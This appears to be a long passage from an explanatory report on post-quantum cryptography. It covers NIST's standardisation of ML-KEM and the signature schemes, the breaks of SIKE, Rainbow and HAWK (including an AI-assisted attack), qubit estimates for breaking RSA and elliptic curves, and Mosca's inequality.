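Officials could not have standardised schemes that didn't exist, so the research of the 1990s and 2000s had to come first. Official interest then turned that research into a programme, and much of the interest came from institutions that had started work before any dramatic event. NIST had already spent three years building a team when the NSA made its announcement, so it could respond within months. In their 2016 report, Chen and colleagues attributed the rise in interest to hardware milestones and the NSA's new guidance. They wrote that the chance to work with researchers "may not come again before practical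 quantum computing is truly imminent".

### NIST's report and call for proposals

NIST released a draft of the report for comment on 3 February 2016 and the final version in April. NIST argued that preparation had to begin whether or not anyone could estimate when a quantum computer would arrive, because the existing public-key systems had taken almost 20 years to deploy and replacing them would also take a long time.

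NIST was not ready to recommend most of the new schemes, because cryptographers had studied them much less than RSA or elliptic curves. It did think it might standardise hash-based signatures within a few years, for limited uses such as signing software. It also warned that none of the known schemes was likely to be a simple replacement for those in use. Most had larger keys, so engineers might have to change the protocols that browsers and servers use to set up secure connections.

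Cryptographers disagreed about how quickly to set standards, and Lange laid out both sides in May 2016. New cryptography takes years to reach users, which favored starting at once. But the available schemes were big or slow, research was likely to produce better ones, and a widely adopted system is hard to replace. The case for waiting resembles the argument for delaying Y2K repairs until better tools appeared, except that waiting also left more traffic exposed to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks.

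Lange's answer was to "recommend now, standardize later". People who needed long-term secrecy could use the most conservative schemes immediately, despite their inconvenience, and switch to smaller or faster ones later. The PQCRYPTO project had already recommended McEliece's scheme for encryption and hash-based schemes for signatures. Because standardization is slow, Lange also wanted it to begin right away.

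In July 2016 Google began testing whether newer schemes were practical, using a small share of connections between its Chrome browser and its own servers. These connections set up keys using both New Hope, a scheme based on a compact form of learning with errors, and an elliptic-curve method. An attacker would have had to break both, so a weakness in New Hope would not have made users less secure. Google ended the experiment later that year, having found no serious obstacle to using New Hope.

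NIST planned to let outside experts attack the candidates for three to five years before standardising any. It had used open contests to choose AES and a later hash function, but it said this process was "not a competition" because it might approve several good schemes rather than pick one winner. It intended to choose at least one algorithm each for public-key encryption, signatures and key exchange. It told federal agencies to be ready to abandon their existing public-key algorithms in as little as ten years, which meant 2026.

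NIST published draft rules for entries in August 2016 and the final version in December. Cryptographers had until 30 November 2017 to submit their schemes.

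## NIST's open selection of new standards, 2016 to 2026

Cryptographers sent NIST 82 schemes by the November 2017 deadline, and NIST accepted 69 into the first round, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST seeks comments on three draft FIPS documents covering post-quantum cryptography*. NIST published standards for three of the schemes in August 2024. It passed over many of the others because it preferred competing schemes, but cryptographers broke several, including two in 2022.

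### How NIST organised the work

NIST published its criteria before anyone submitted a scheme, so designers knew it would judge security first, then speed and the size of keys and messages. It posted each accepted entry online for anyone to study. In a later contest for extra signature schemes, a typical entry included a specification and working software. NIST promises in *Round 3 Additional Signatures* to publish every relevant comment in full.

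After each round, NIST kept the stronger candidates and explained its choices in a report. Between rounds, teams could correct mistakes or merge their schemes. In the signature contest, for example, MIRA and MiRitH merged to become Mirath.

NIST could not have done all the analysis itself. Only 14 people wrote its *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues). Outside researchers could look for attacks without NIST's permission or money. They had good reason to, because a successful attack makes a good publication, and a team that breaks a rival's scheme improves the chances of its own. NIST asked for more attacks in its *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, explaining that earlier ones had influenced which schemes it chose and had corrected design mistakes in some that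 it later standardised.

NIST also wanted schemes from several mathematical families, because one discovery might break a whole family. Żarski and colleagues point out that calling a scheme "quantum-resistant" means only that nobody knows of an efficient attack on it. For most schemes, nobody has proved that such an attack is impossible.

### The choices of 2022 to 2025

In July 2022 NIST chose Kyber for key establishment and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon use lattices, the high-dimensional grids behind learning with errors. SPHINCS+ is based on hash functions, like its predecessor SPHINCS.

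NIST then had to turn the schemes into Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which are precise enough for two companies to write compatible software. In August 2023 it published three drafts and gave the public about three months to comment. As NIST's *Request for Comments on Draft FIPS-203, Draft FIPS-204, and Draft FIPS-205* (2023) explains, the agency would then revise the drafts and send them to the Secretary of Commerce for approval. The final versions appeared on 13 August 2024 with new names:

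- ML-KEM (FIPS 203), from Kyber, for key establishment
- ML-DSA (FIPS 204), from Dilithium, for signatures
- SLH-DSA (FIPS 205), from SPHINCS+, for signatures

If somebody broke lattice schemes, SLH-DSA would still provide signatures, but ML-KEM had no substitute. NIST therefore continued to study other key-establishment schemes in a fourth round, and on 11 March 2025 it chose HQC. Like McEliece's 1978 scheme, HQC uses error-correcting codes, but its keys are much smaller. Dustin Moody, who leads the project, said NIST wanted a backup "based on a different math approach than ML-KEM", and told organisations to continue adopting ML-KEM in the meantime. SecurityWeek reported that NIST expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027.

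### How ML-KEM sets up a key

KEM stands for key-encapsulation mechanism. In a KEM, one side picks a random secret and encrypts it with the other side's public key, and both sides then derive the shared key from that secret. In Diffie–Hellman, by contrast, each side contributes a number, and both sides derive the shared key from the two numbers.

ML-KEM encrypts the secret with a compact form of learning with errors. It works much like the small example in the previous section, where the receiver's secrets were x and y and the sender added 0 or 50 to send one bit. In ML-KEM, the numbers start again from zero at 3,329 instead of 100, so the sender adds 0 or 1,665. The middle of its three sizes, ML-KEM-768, has 768 unknowns and sends 256 bits at once.

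When a browser connects to a server, the two carry out these steps:

1. The browser creates a key pair and sends the public key.
2. The server picks 256 random bits and hashes them together with a hash of the public key. This gives it the shared key and a second number, which determines every random choice in the encryption.
3. The server encrypts the 256 bits and sends the result.
4. The browser decrypts the bits and hashes them in the same way, so it gets the same shared key and the same second number.
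5. The browser repeats the server's encryption and compares the result with what it received. If they differ, it continues with a useless random-looking key.

Without the last step, an attacker could discover the private key by sending altered messages. In the small example, the sender transmits 14, 29 and 44 to send a 0, and the receiver subtracts 14x + 29y, which is 41, from the last number. An attacker could send 14, 29 and 45, then change the last number to 46, 47 and so on, watching how the receiver reacts. The receiver starts reading a 1 at 66, because 66 − 41 = 25, which is halfway to 50. The attacker now knows that 14x + 29y = 41. This equation has no error in it, and a second one like it would usually be enough to find both secrets.

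The comparison in step 5 prevents this because repeating the encryption never produces the altered message. The attacker sees only that the connection has failed, whichever way the receiver read the bit.

An ML-KEM-768 public key is 1,184 bytes. The 768 published answers take 12 bits each, or 1,152 bytes in total, and the other 32 bytes are a seed from which both sides generate the rest of the equations. The server's reply is 1,088 bytes. Elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman typically sends 32 bytes in each direction, so ML-KEM sends about 35 times as much data, but still only about two kilobytes in total.

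### The size of the new signatures

The table uses figures from *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*, a 2026 article by Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. Sizes are in bytes, and signing times are multiples of ML-DSA's.

| Scheme | Basis | Public key | Signature | Signing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (old) | Elliptic curve | 32 | 64 | 0.15 |
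| RSA-2048 (old) | Factoring | 272 | 256 | 80 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattice | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 |
| FN-DSA-512 (from Falcon) | Lattice | 897 | 666 | 3 |
| HAWK-512 (withdrawn) | Lattice | 1,024 | 555 | 0.25 |
| SQIsign I (candidate) | Isogenies | 65 | 148 | 300 |

An ML-DSA signature is about 38 times as long as one from Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme. SLH-DSA is the more cautious choice because it relies only on hash functions, but its signatures are three times as long as ML-DSA's and take thousands of times as long to make. In April 2026 NIST (2026) proposed six more versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of messages. One of them halves the signature to 3,856 bytes, but signing with it takes seven million times as long as with ML-DSA, according to Cloudflare's figures.

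These drawbacks explain why NIST asked for more signature schemes soon after choosing the first three. According to a slide in the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), NIST mainly wanted general-purpose schemes that did not use structured lattices, and was also interested in short signatures that were fast to verify. Any new lattice scheme would have to "significantly outperform" Dilithium and Falcon or offer substantial extra security.

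Designers submitted 50 schemes by June 2023, and NIST accepted 40. It cut the list to 14 in October 2024 and to nine on 14 May 2026.

### Rainbow and SIKE

In 2022 cryptographers broke Rainbow, a multivariate signature scheme, with an attack that runs on ordinary computers.

In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE, a key-establishment scheme based on isogenies, to the fourth round. Within weeks, researchers showed they could recover its secret keys with a single-core PC, as Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody* reported. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the time at an hour on a laptop. Larger keys would not have made SIKE secure, because the attack's running time grows too slowly with key size.

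Anyone who had replaced RSA with SIKE alone would therefore have been less secure, because an ordinary computer can break SIKE but not RSA at the usual sizes. A hurried switch to protect traffic from future quantum computers could have exposed that traffic immediately.

SIKE had passed three rounds of review and NIST had just promoted it when it was broken, but NIST had not yet standardised it. Moody argued that the failure showed the selection process was working. The process did give researchers time to find the attack, but NIST had misjudged SIKE when it promoted the scheme.

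### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine signature candidates in May 2026. Its signatures were less than a quarter the length of ML-DSA's and it signed four times as fast, but its designers withdrew it two months later.

HAWK's private key is a way of disguising a plain square grid. On squared paper, two arrows are enough to describe the grid, one going a single square right and the other a single square up. A longer pair describes it equally well. If arrow A goes two squares right and one up, and arrow B goes one right and one up, combinations of A and B still reach every point.

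The public key describes the lengths of the disguised arrows and the angle between them, but not their directions. For A and B, it would contain their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 3, which together with the lengths determines the angle.

An attacker looks for combinations with a length of 1. The squared length of A − B is 5 − 2 × 3 + 2 = 1, and that of 2B − A is 4 × 2 − 4 × 3 + 5 = 1. These two arrows are at right angles, so the attacker has found the square grid and can forge signatures. The search is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512 uses 1,024 dimensions.

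The attack on HAWK used symmetry. A square grid, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn, but the disguise hides its symmetries. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that anyone who knew a suitable hidden symmetry could search a lattice with at most half as many dimensions. They knew of no way to find one, so they concluded that HAWK remained secure. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers.

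On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a way to find the symmetry. The method, described in Straznickas and Weis's *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, uses the public key to build a second lattice with half as many dimensions as the first. The symmetry is one of the shortest arrows in this lattice, and finding short arrows is a standard task for attack programs. These programs work on a block of dimensions at a time, and the computation they need rises exponentially with block size. For HAWK-512, the attack reduces the necessary block from 452 dimensions to 257.

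Anthropic tested the attack on HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that the designers had offered as a target. The attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It recovers a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the sizes meant for real use, are still impractical to attack. Straznickas and Weis estimate that the number of elementary operations needed fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. But NIST defines its lowest security category by the work needed to search for an AES-128 key. That search may need 2¹²⁸ tries, each with many operations, so HAWK-512 no longer comes close to that level.

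The HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but removed the advantage over ML-DSA and Falcon that NIST required of a new lattice scheme. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the team knowingly took a risk for efficiency and went "one step too far". The attack does not work against Falcon or lattice schemes in general.

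### What AI contributed to the HAWK result

According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked.

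The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. Anthropic describes the human help as project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas. Straznickas and Weis, the paper's two human authors, write that most of the mathematical discoveries were "AI-assisted" and that their own role was mainly to direct, organise and verify the work.

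This account comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. NIST lists HAWK as withdrawn but gives no reason, so the listing doesn't confirm what AI did. The best outside evidence is that Ducas and Daniël van Gent, who had worked on the problem themselves and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, were both impressed by the model's contribution.

Van Gent now believes that he and Pulles were "only one modest step" from an attack, and Ducas said that three or four earlier attempts had come very close. He thinks finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. Later that week, a person reached similar results. The model's contribution was real, but it probably brought the discovery forward by much less than the two years HAWK had spent under expert review.

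The model also had more than one promising line of attack on HAWK. In 2024 other researchers had found a symmetry that broke one of the scheme's original security assumptions, and the designers had amended it. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted a separate claim about how the scheme behaves when an attacker chooses the public key. When NIST advanced HAWK in May 2026, it asked for more analysis of the scheme's underlying lattice problem.

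Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it more than a month later. This was easy to arrange because nobody was relying on HAWK. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers have not yet decided what to do if a model breaks a scheme in wide use.

### Falcon and the remaining signature schemes

NIST chose Falcon in 2022 but had not finished its standard by 30 September 2026, according to Żarski and colleagues. The scheme, which NIST renamed FN-DSA, will become FIPS 206. Its signatures are much shorter than ML-DSA's, but signing uses floating-point numbers, the rounded fractions that computers use. Different processors can round them differently, which makes it hard to write a standard that gives safe and consistent results everywhere. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* lists floating point among the scheme's special challenges.

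The approval process added to the delay. *Quantum-Ready FN-DSA (FIPS 206) Nears Draft Approval from NIST* (Kelly, 2025) reported that the NIST team had submitted a draft for approval on 28 August 2025. In September, Perlner described it as basically written. In mid-2026, Cloudflare was still expecting it "imminently".

Eight candidates remained in the separate signature contest in early December 2026. Four are multivariate schemes, from the same family as Rainbow. Another, SQIsign, uses isogenies, as SIKE did, but relies on different assumptions. NIST continued to consider both families after Rainbow and SIKE failed. This keeps more kinds of mathematics available, but these five candidates need especially careful study.

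NIST expects the current round to take about two years, as Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*. NIST would then need more time to write and approve standards. Cloudflare concludes that none of the schemes in this round will be ready for the first migration and that organisations should use ML-DSA.

### Whether eight years was too long

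NIST took seven years and eight months to go from its call for proposals to the first standards. Designers had the first 11 months to prepare their entries. Outside experts then had four years and eight months to attack the entries before NIST made its choices. Writing, revising and approving the standards took another 25 months.

During that time, anyone could record encrypted traffic to decrypt later, and the standards were only the start of the migration. NIST has found that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). Finishing the standards a year earlier could have protected another year's worth of secrets.

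Some cryptographers thought NIST was moving too fast. In *Lattice Sieving Improvement and Concerns*, a pseudonymous post to NIST's mailing list, Heiser (2021) complained that post-quantum cryptography was "not yet stable" and that deadlines were driving the process anyway. In September 2025, Mattsson (2025) asked NIST to allow more time between the first draft and the final version of FIPS 206 and the HQC standard, and to consider publishing several drafts.

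NIST had planned to give researchers three to five years to try to break the candidates in public. A three-year period would have ended in November 2020, well before researchers broke SIKE. NIST might not have standardised SIKE by then, but it would have had much less reason to reject it. Nobody has broken ML-KEM, so NIST could safely have published it sooner, but in 2020 nobody could be sure which of the surviving schemes would last.

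The 25 months after the choice are harder to justify. Engineers need precise standards, and public comments can catch mistakes, but much of the work of drafting and reviewing the standards didn't depend on finding new attacks. NIST could perhaps have drafted standards for the leading candidates during the last round and discarded any it didn't need. The wasted work would have been minor compared with a year's delay for everyone waiting for a standard.

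Organisations could also start before the standards were final by combining a new scheme with an old one, as Google did in its 2016 test. If the new scheme failed as SIKE did, the old one would still keep out anyone without a quantum computer. But the old scheme would not protect recorded traffic from a future quantum computer, so users still needed a new scheme that would stay secure.

AI may let researchers do more of this scrutiny in less time. In July 2026, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that includes both easier and full-strength schemes. The Hacker News reports that five AI models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and from six to 12 of the full-strength ones. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking,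 because the world is just starting to rely on new mathematical problems.

People still have to check what the models find. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because running the program shows whether it recovers a working key. Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, but nobody can run it because it would need about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model took about a week to devise this attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it before they were confident it was correct.

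A model's failure to find an attack is even harder to interpret, and it is weak evidence that a scheme is safe. Mythos Preview's first responses firmly ruled out any improvement to the attacks on AES, and it found an improvement only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep trying. NIST would therefore be unwise to shorten its rounds because a model found nothing.

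## Estimates of when quantum computers will break encryption

NIST took almost eight years to produce its first post-quantum standards, and organisations will need years more to install them. Whether that is soon enough depends on when somebody builds a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). Researchers can calculate how big the machine would have to be, but not when it will be built. They design the whole attack on paper, count its operations and add the qubits needed for error correction.

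Estimates of how many qubits are needed depend heavily on the hardware they assume. A machine needs fewer spare qubits if it makes fewer errors or if each qubit can interact directly with more of the others. The hardware also affects how long the calculation takes, because the computer must repeatedly check its qubits for errors, and each round of checks takes anywhere from about a microsecond to several milliseconds. An estimate with fewer qubits may therefore describe a machine that is harder to build.

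### From 20 million qubits to under a million

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. They assumed a flat grid on which each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbours, one error per 1,000 operations, and one microsecond for each round of error checks. They considered these assumptions plausible for superconducting qubits, which are small electrical circuits. Estimates from the previous ten years, made under somewhat different assumptions, had ranged from 170 million to 6.5 billion qubits.

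Craig Gidney of Google later repeated the estimate with the same assumptions. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) put the requirement at under one million qubits running for less than a week.

Most of the reduction came from using fewer logical qubits. Earlier methods had to hold numbers as long as the RSA number, and the 2019 design needed about 6,190 logical qubits. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to use much smaller intermediate numbers, but their method took about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. (A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the computing resources the attacks need.) Gidney cut the gate count to 6.5 billion while using only about 1,400 logical qubits.

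Most of these logical qubits are idle at any moment, so he packed them more densely than the active ones. His total has three parts:

- 1,280 idle logical qubits, at 430 physical qubits each, take 550,400.
- 131 active logical qubits, at 1,352 each, take 177,112.
- The work area that carries out the operations takes 170,352.

That makes 897,864 qubits, which Gidney rounded up to a million to leave some slack. One run takes about 12 hours, and the attack needs about nine runs on average. After allowing for runs that errors would spoil, he estimated five days and rounded up to a week.

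The longer run time doesn't explain the smaller machine. Gidney and Ekerå had also described a slower version of their design, which took six days and still needed 16 million qubits. For roughly the same run time, the number of qubits required fell by a factor of about 18 in six years, with no change in the assumed hardware. An organisation that had planned around the 2019 figure could have missed this reduction even if it had followed every advance in hardware.

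Gidney saw no way to reduce the number by another factor of ten unless he changed his assumptions about the hardware. Others soon did.

### Smaller machines on different hardware

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) assumes different connections between qubits than Gidney did. Gidney used the surface code, an error-correction method that needs links only between neighbouring qubits but stores each logical qubit separately. At one common level of protection, each logical qubit takes up 1,151 physical qubits. Webster and colleagues, who work at the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, used codes that store 16 logical qubits together in 1,020 physical ones, or about 64 each. They estimated that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in about a month, with the same error rate and speed that Gidney assumed.

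These codes need links between qubits that are not neighbours. Google researchers doubt that using these codes would make the machine easier to build. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out that each qubit would need links to ten others, which engineers can't lay out on a flat surface. The design also needs a fast decoder, the software that uses each round of checks to work out which errors have occurred. Webster and colleagues left the decoder for future work.

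The estimate also depends on fast hardware. If each round of checks took a millisecond instead of a microsecond, the computation would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month.

Neutral atoms are slow in this way, but they solve the connectivity problem because the machine holds each atom in a focused laser beam and can move it next to any other. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* that about 102,000 atoms could break RSA-2048 in 97 days, with millisecond rounds. The 10,000 in their title is the minimum for running the attack at all. Their fastest attack on elliptic curves would take about ten days with 26,000 atoms, and breaking RSA-2048 with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would take roughly a hundred times as long.

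Webster and colleagues were much less optimistic about slow hardware. With the same millisecond rounds and an error rate ten times lower, their design needs about a million qubits to finish in three months. Much of the difference must therefore come from the two teams' designs, and nobody has built either machine.

A third group changed the qubit itself. Qubits are prone to two kinds of error. A bit flip swaps 0 and 1, while a phase flip changes how the parts of a superposition combine. The French company Alice & Bob is developing "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that make bit flips extremely rare but phase flips somewhat more common. Error correction then mainly has to catch phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits.

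In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that 22,593 cat qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob. They assumed no bit flips, which in practice means that a qubit would have to last about 100 years between them. A much smaller test calculation would require two months between flips, and even that is far longer than anyone has measured. If a bit flip occurred about once an hour, breaking RSA-2048 would require extra protection and about 45,000 qubits.

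| RSA-2048 estimate | Physical qubits | Error rate | Connections | Round of checks | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 0.1% | Nearest neighbours on a flat grid | 1 microsecond | 8 hours |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | 0.1% | Nearest neighbours on a flat grid | 1 microsecond | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | 0.1% | Longer links, up to a fixed distance | 1 microsecond | About a month |
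| Cain and colleagues | 102,000 | 0.1% | Any, by moving atoms | 1 millisecond | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | Chip with two facing layers | 1 microsecond | 3.14 days |

Only the first two rows describe the same kind of machine. Across all five rows, the requirement falls almost a thousandfold in seven years, but much of that fall comes from assuming hardware that nobody has yet made.

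### Google's estimate for elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve keys are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA keys that are equally hard for an ordinary computer, because they are much shorter. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures. Like Gidney, they assumed a flat grid of qubits and a 0.1% error rate. They compared this with an earlier estimate of about 9 million qubits for a machine that computes with light.

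The attack has two versions. One uses at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Gidney's attack on RSA needs a similar number of logical qubits but about 70 times as many gates as the first version, so it takes days rather than minutes. If the control electronics need 10 microseconds to react to each gate and other overheads add 50% to the total time, the version with 70 million gates takes about 18 minutes.

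The attacker can do half of this work before choosing a target, which leaves about nine minutes of computation. That matters for Bitcoin because a payment can reveal the payer's public key about ten minutes before the network records it. A fast machine might find the private key in that time and forge a competing payment. A slower one, such as a neutral-atom computer, could still attack keys that have been public for longer. Babbush and colleagues estimate that such keys protect up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins. Some owners have lost their private keys, so they can't move the coins to safer cryptography.

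Google's team had published its earlier attacks in full, but this time it withheld the circuits, the detailed lists of operations, because Babbush and colleagues feared that attackers might use them. They still published the estimate because they thought keeping it secret would leave people believing they had more time than they did. Software researchers who find a flaw face a similar choice, and they usually wait for a fix before publishing the details.

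Readers would normally have to take such an estimate on trust. Google's team instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The statement here was that the team had a circuit of a certain size for adding two points on the curve, the step that dominates the cost of the attack. The method works like this:

1. The team publishes a hash of the secret circuit, which acts as a fingerprint. Changing the circuit afterwards would change the hash.
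2. A program uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,000 random test inputs, so the team can't simply choose easy ones.
3. The program runs the circuit on these inputs and checks the answers.
4. Other software produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and the circuit passed. Anyone can verify this proof without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that was wrong for one input in 1,000 would have only about one chance in 8,000 of getting all 9,000 answers right. The attack can also tolerate a few wrong answers, so the test is convincing. But the proof doesn't cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about hardware and error correction.

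In June 2026, according to Żarski and colleagues, other researchers openly published a circuit design that needed similar resources. Anyone could then submit improvements to the point-addition step to a public benchmark called ECDSA.fail, which scored each entry by multiplying its logical qubits by its Toffoli gates. By late July, the best entry used 1,151 logical qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates per addition. Its score was less than half that of the reference circuit, though the two were counted slightly differently. Żarski and colleagues describe this progress as partly AI-assisted.

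Google's secrecy therefore kept a comparable design from the public for only about three months. Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes years, so the delay gave defenders very little extra time. It probably made no difference to attackers either, because no existing machine could run any of these circuits.

### How far the hardware has to go

In late September 2026, quantum computers still had no more than a few thousand physical qubits. A qubit is useful for code-breaking only if it works with all the others, accurately and for a long time, so even that count can overstate a computer's ability to break encryption.

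Cain and colleagues report that experimenters had trapped 6,100 neutral atoms in one array but had not computed with them. Separate experiments had run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms. Another group had produced 360,000 laser traps but had not put atoms in them. The error-corrected experiments needed several milliseconds for each round of checks, while the estimate assumes one millisecond. Cain and colleagues think engineers can combine these advances in one machine, though they acknowledge that this will take substantial work.

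Error rates have improved more convincingly. Error correction helps only when the hardware's error rate is below a threshold. Above it, adding qubits adds errors faster than the machine can correct them. Experiments with atoms have reached error rates of half the threshold, so larger machines of the same quality should be more reliable.

How much larger quantum computers must become depends on the type of machine. Google's Willow chip, announced in 2024, has 105 superconducting qubits, and that number would have to double about 12 times to reach 500,000. Going from 500 atoms to 26,000 would take fewer than six doublings. If both numbers doubled every two years, the first would take about 24 years and the second less than 12. Companies hope to go much faster, and future improvements to the attack could reduce both targets.

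In *Brace for impact*, Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025) compared the falling estimates with companies' published plans for larger machines. In an updated version that includes the 2026 estimates, the planned machines first meet the estimated requirements in the late 2020s, or in the early 2030s under more cautious assumptions. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues give 2027 to 2033 as the first plausible window for a CRQC but stress that this isn't a prediction.

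The estimated window is probably somewhat early because it relies on companies meeting their own targets, some of which come from documents written for investors. One company plans to go from 100 qubits in 2025 to 2 million in 2030, which would require doubling the number about every four months. A company could miss such a target by several years and still be making rapid progress.

### Why some people expect a longer wait

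Sceptics can point out that the recent fall in the estimates came almost entirely from theoretical work. A better algorithm reduces the number of qubits needed, but it doesn't help engineers build them. The smallest estimates also require the most ambitious hardware. Babbush and colleagues, who have good reason to take the threat seriously, think that a machine with half a million qubits on a flat grid would probably be easier to build than a smaller one with complicated links between its qubits.

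Many of the researchers who make these estimates work for companies that hope to build quantum computers or sell designs for them, which gives them a reason to prefer optimistic assumptions. But they state those assumptions openly, so other researchers can vary them and see how much the estimate changes.

A simpler sceptical argument is that quantum computers still can't factor anything useful. In 2015 the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm was still 21. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues report that nobody has yet run the elliptic-curve version from start to finish on the type of curve that Bitcoin uses. Their easiest practice problem involves a group of only 31 points, which is small enough to solve by hand.

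These records are a poor guide to progress, however, because factoring large numbers becomes possible quite suddenly. A machine without error correction can perform perhaps thousands of operations before errors ruin the result, and breaking RSA-2048 takes billions. While engineers are still learning to correct errors, they can greatly improve the hardware without being able to factor a much larger number.

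Once error correction works on a large scale, moving to longer keys is a much smaller step. Gidney estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit RSA number takes 742 logical qubits and 1.1 billion Toffoli gates, while a 2,048-bit number takes 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion gates. Doubling the key length therefore requires only about twice as many logical qubits. The record for the largest number factored by a quantum computer could stay tiny for years and then pass the key sizes in everyday use within a few generations of machines.

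Small factoring problems also leave out difficult parts of the real attack. As a better test, Pappalardo and colleagues suggest solving a discrete logarithm problem with a 512-bit prime and an 80-bit exponent. Ordinary computers can already solve it, so a quantum solution would put no new secrets at risk, but it would require every component of the RSA-2048 attack. They estimate that the test would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes.

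It would still be a late warning, because the full attack on RSA-2048 needs only 3.4 times as many cat qubits, although they would also have to go much longer without a bit flip. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues offer a more gradual series of problems, with elliptic curves from 6 to 256 bits. But a public test works as a warning only if the team that passes it announces the result.

Error rates, the number of working logical qubits and the number of operations a machine can perform without a mistake are better signs of progress. By those measures, the sceptics have a strong case that nobody will break RSA in the next year or two. Their case is much weaker for 2035, because hardware and attacks could both improve a great deal by then. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he wants organisations to start phasing out vulnerable systems then because he prefers "security to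 not be contingent on progress being slow."

### Mosca's inequality

An organisation can decide how urgently to act without settling when a CRQC will exist. Michele Mosca, who edited the proceedings of the 2014 PQCrypto meeting, proposed a simple way to do this. In his method, X is the number of years secrets must last, Y is the number of years migration will take, and Z is the number of years until a CRQC exists.

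Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and its migration to new encryption takes five. The last record it sends with the old encryption goes out in year 5 and must stay secret until year 15. If a quantum computer able to break the old encryption (a CRQC) arrives in year 12, anyone who saved a copy of that transmission can read it three years too soon. More generally, let X be the number of years data must stay secret, Y the number of years migration takes, and Z the number of years until a CRQC arrives. If X + Y > Z, some data can be read while it must still be secret.

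Nobody knows Z, but the hospital can assign probabilities to a range of dates instead of picking one. Suppose, for illustration only, that the chance of a CRQC is 10% within five years, 30% within ten, 50% within 15 and 70% within 20, and that it rises steadily between those points. The remaining 30% covers later dates and the possibility that nobody ever builds one.

With a five-year migration, X + Y is 15, so there is a 50% chance that at least some records will be exposed. If the migration takes ten years, the chance is 70%.

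The amount of exposed data changes more than this suggests. A record sent today has a 30% chance of being exposed, which is the chance that the machine arrives within ten years. For a record sent in year 10, the chance is 70%. If the hospital sends the same amount of data every year and an eavesdropper records all of it, a ten-year migration exposes an average of 50% of ten years' traffic, or five years' worth. In a five-year migration, the chance rises only from 30% to 50%, so the average exposure is 40% of five years' traffic, or two years' worth.

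For most signatures X is zero, because the hospital only has to finish replacing them before the machine arrives.

| | Five-year migration | Ten-year migration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some records are exposed | 50% | 70% |
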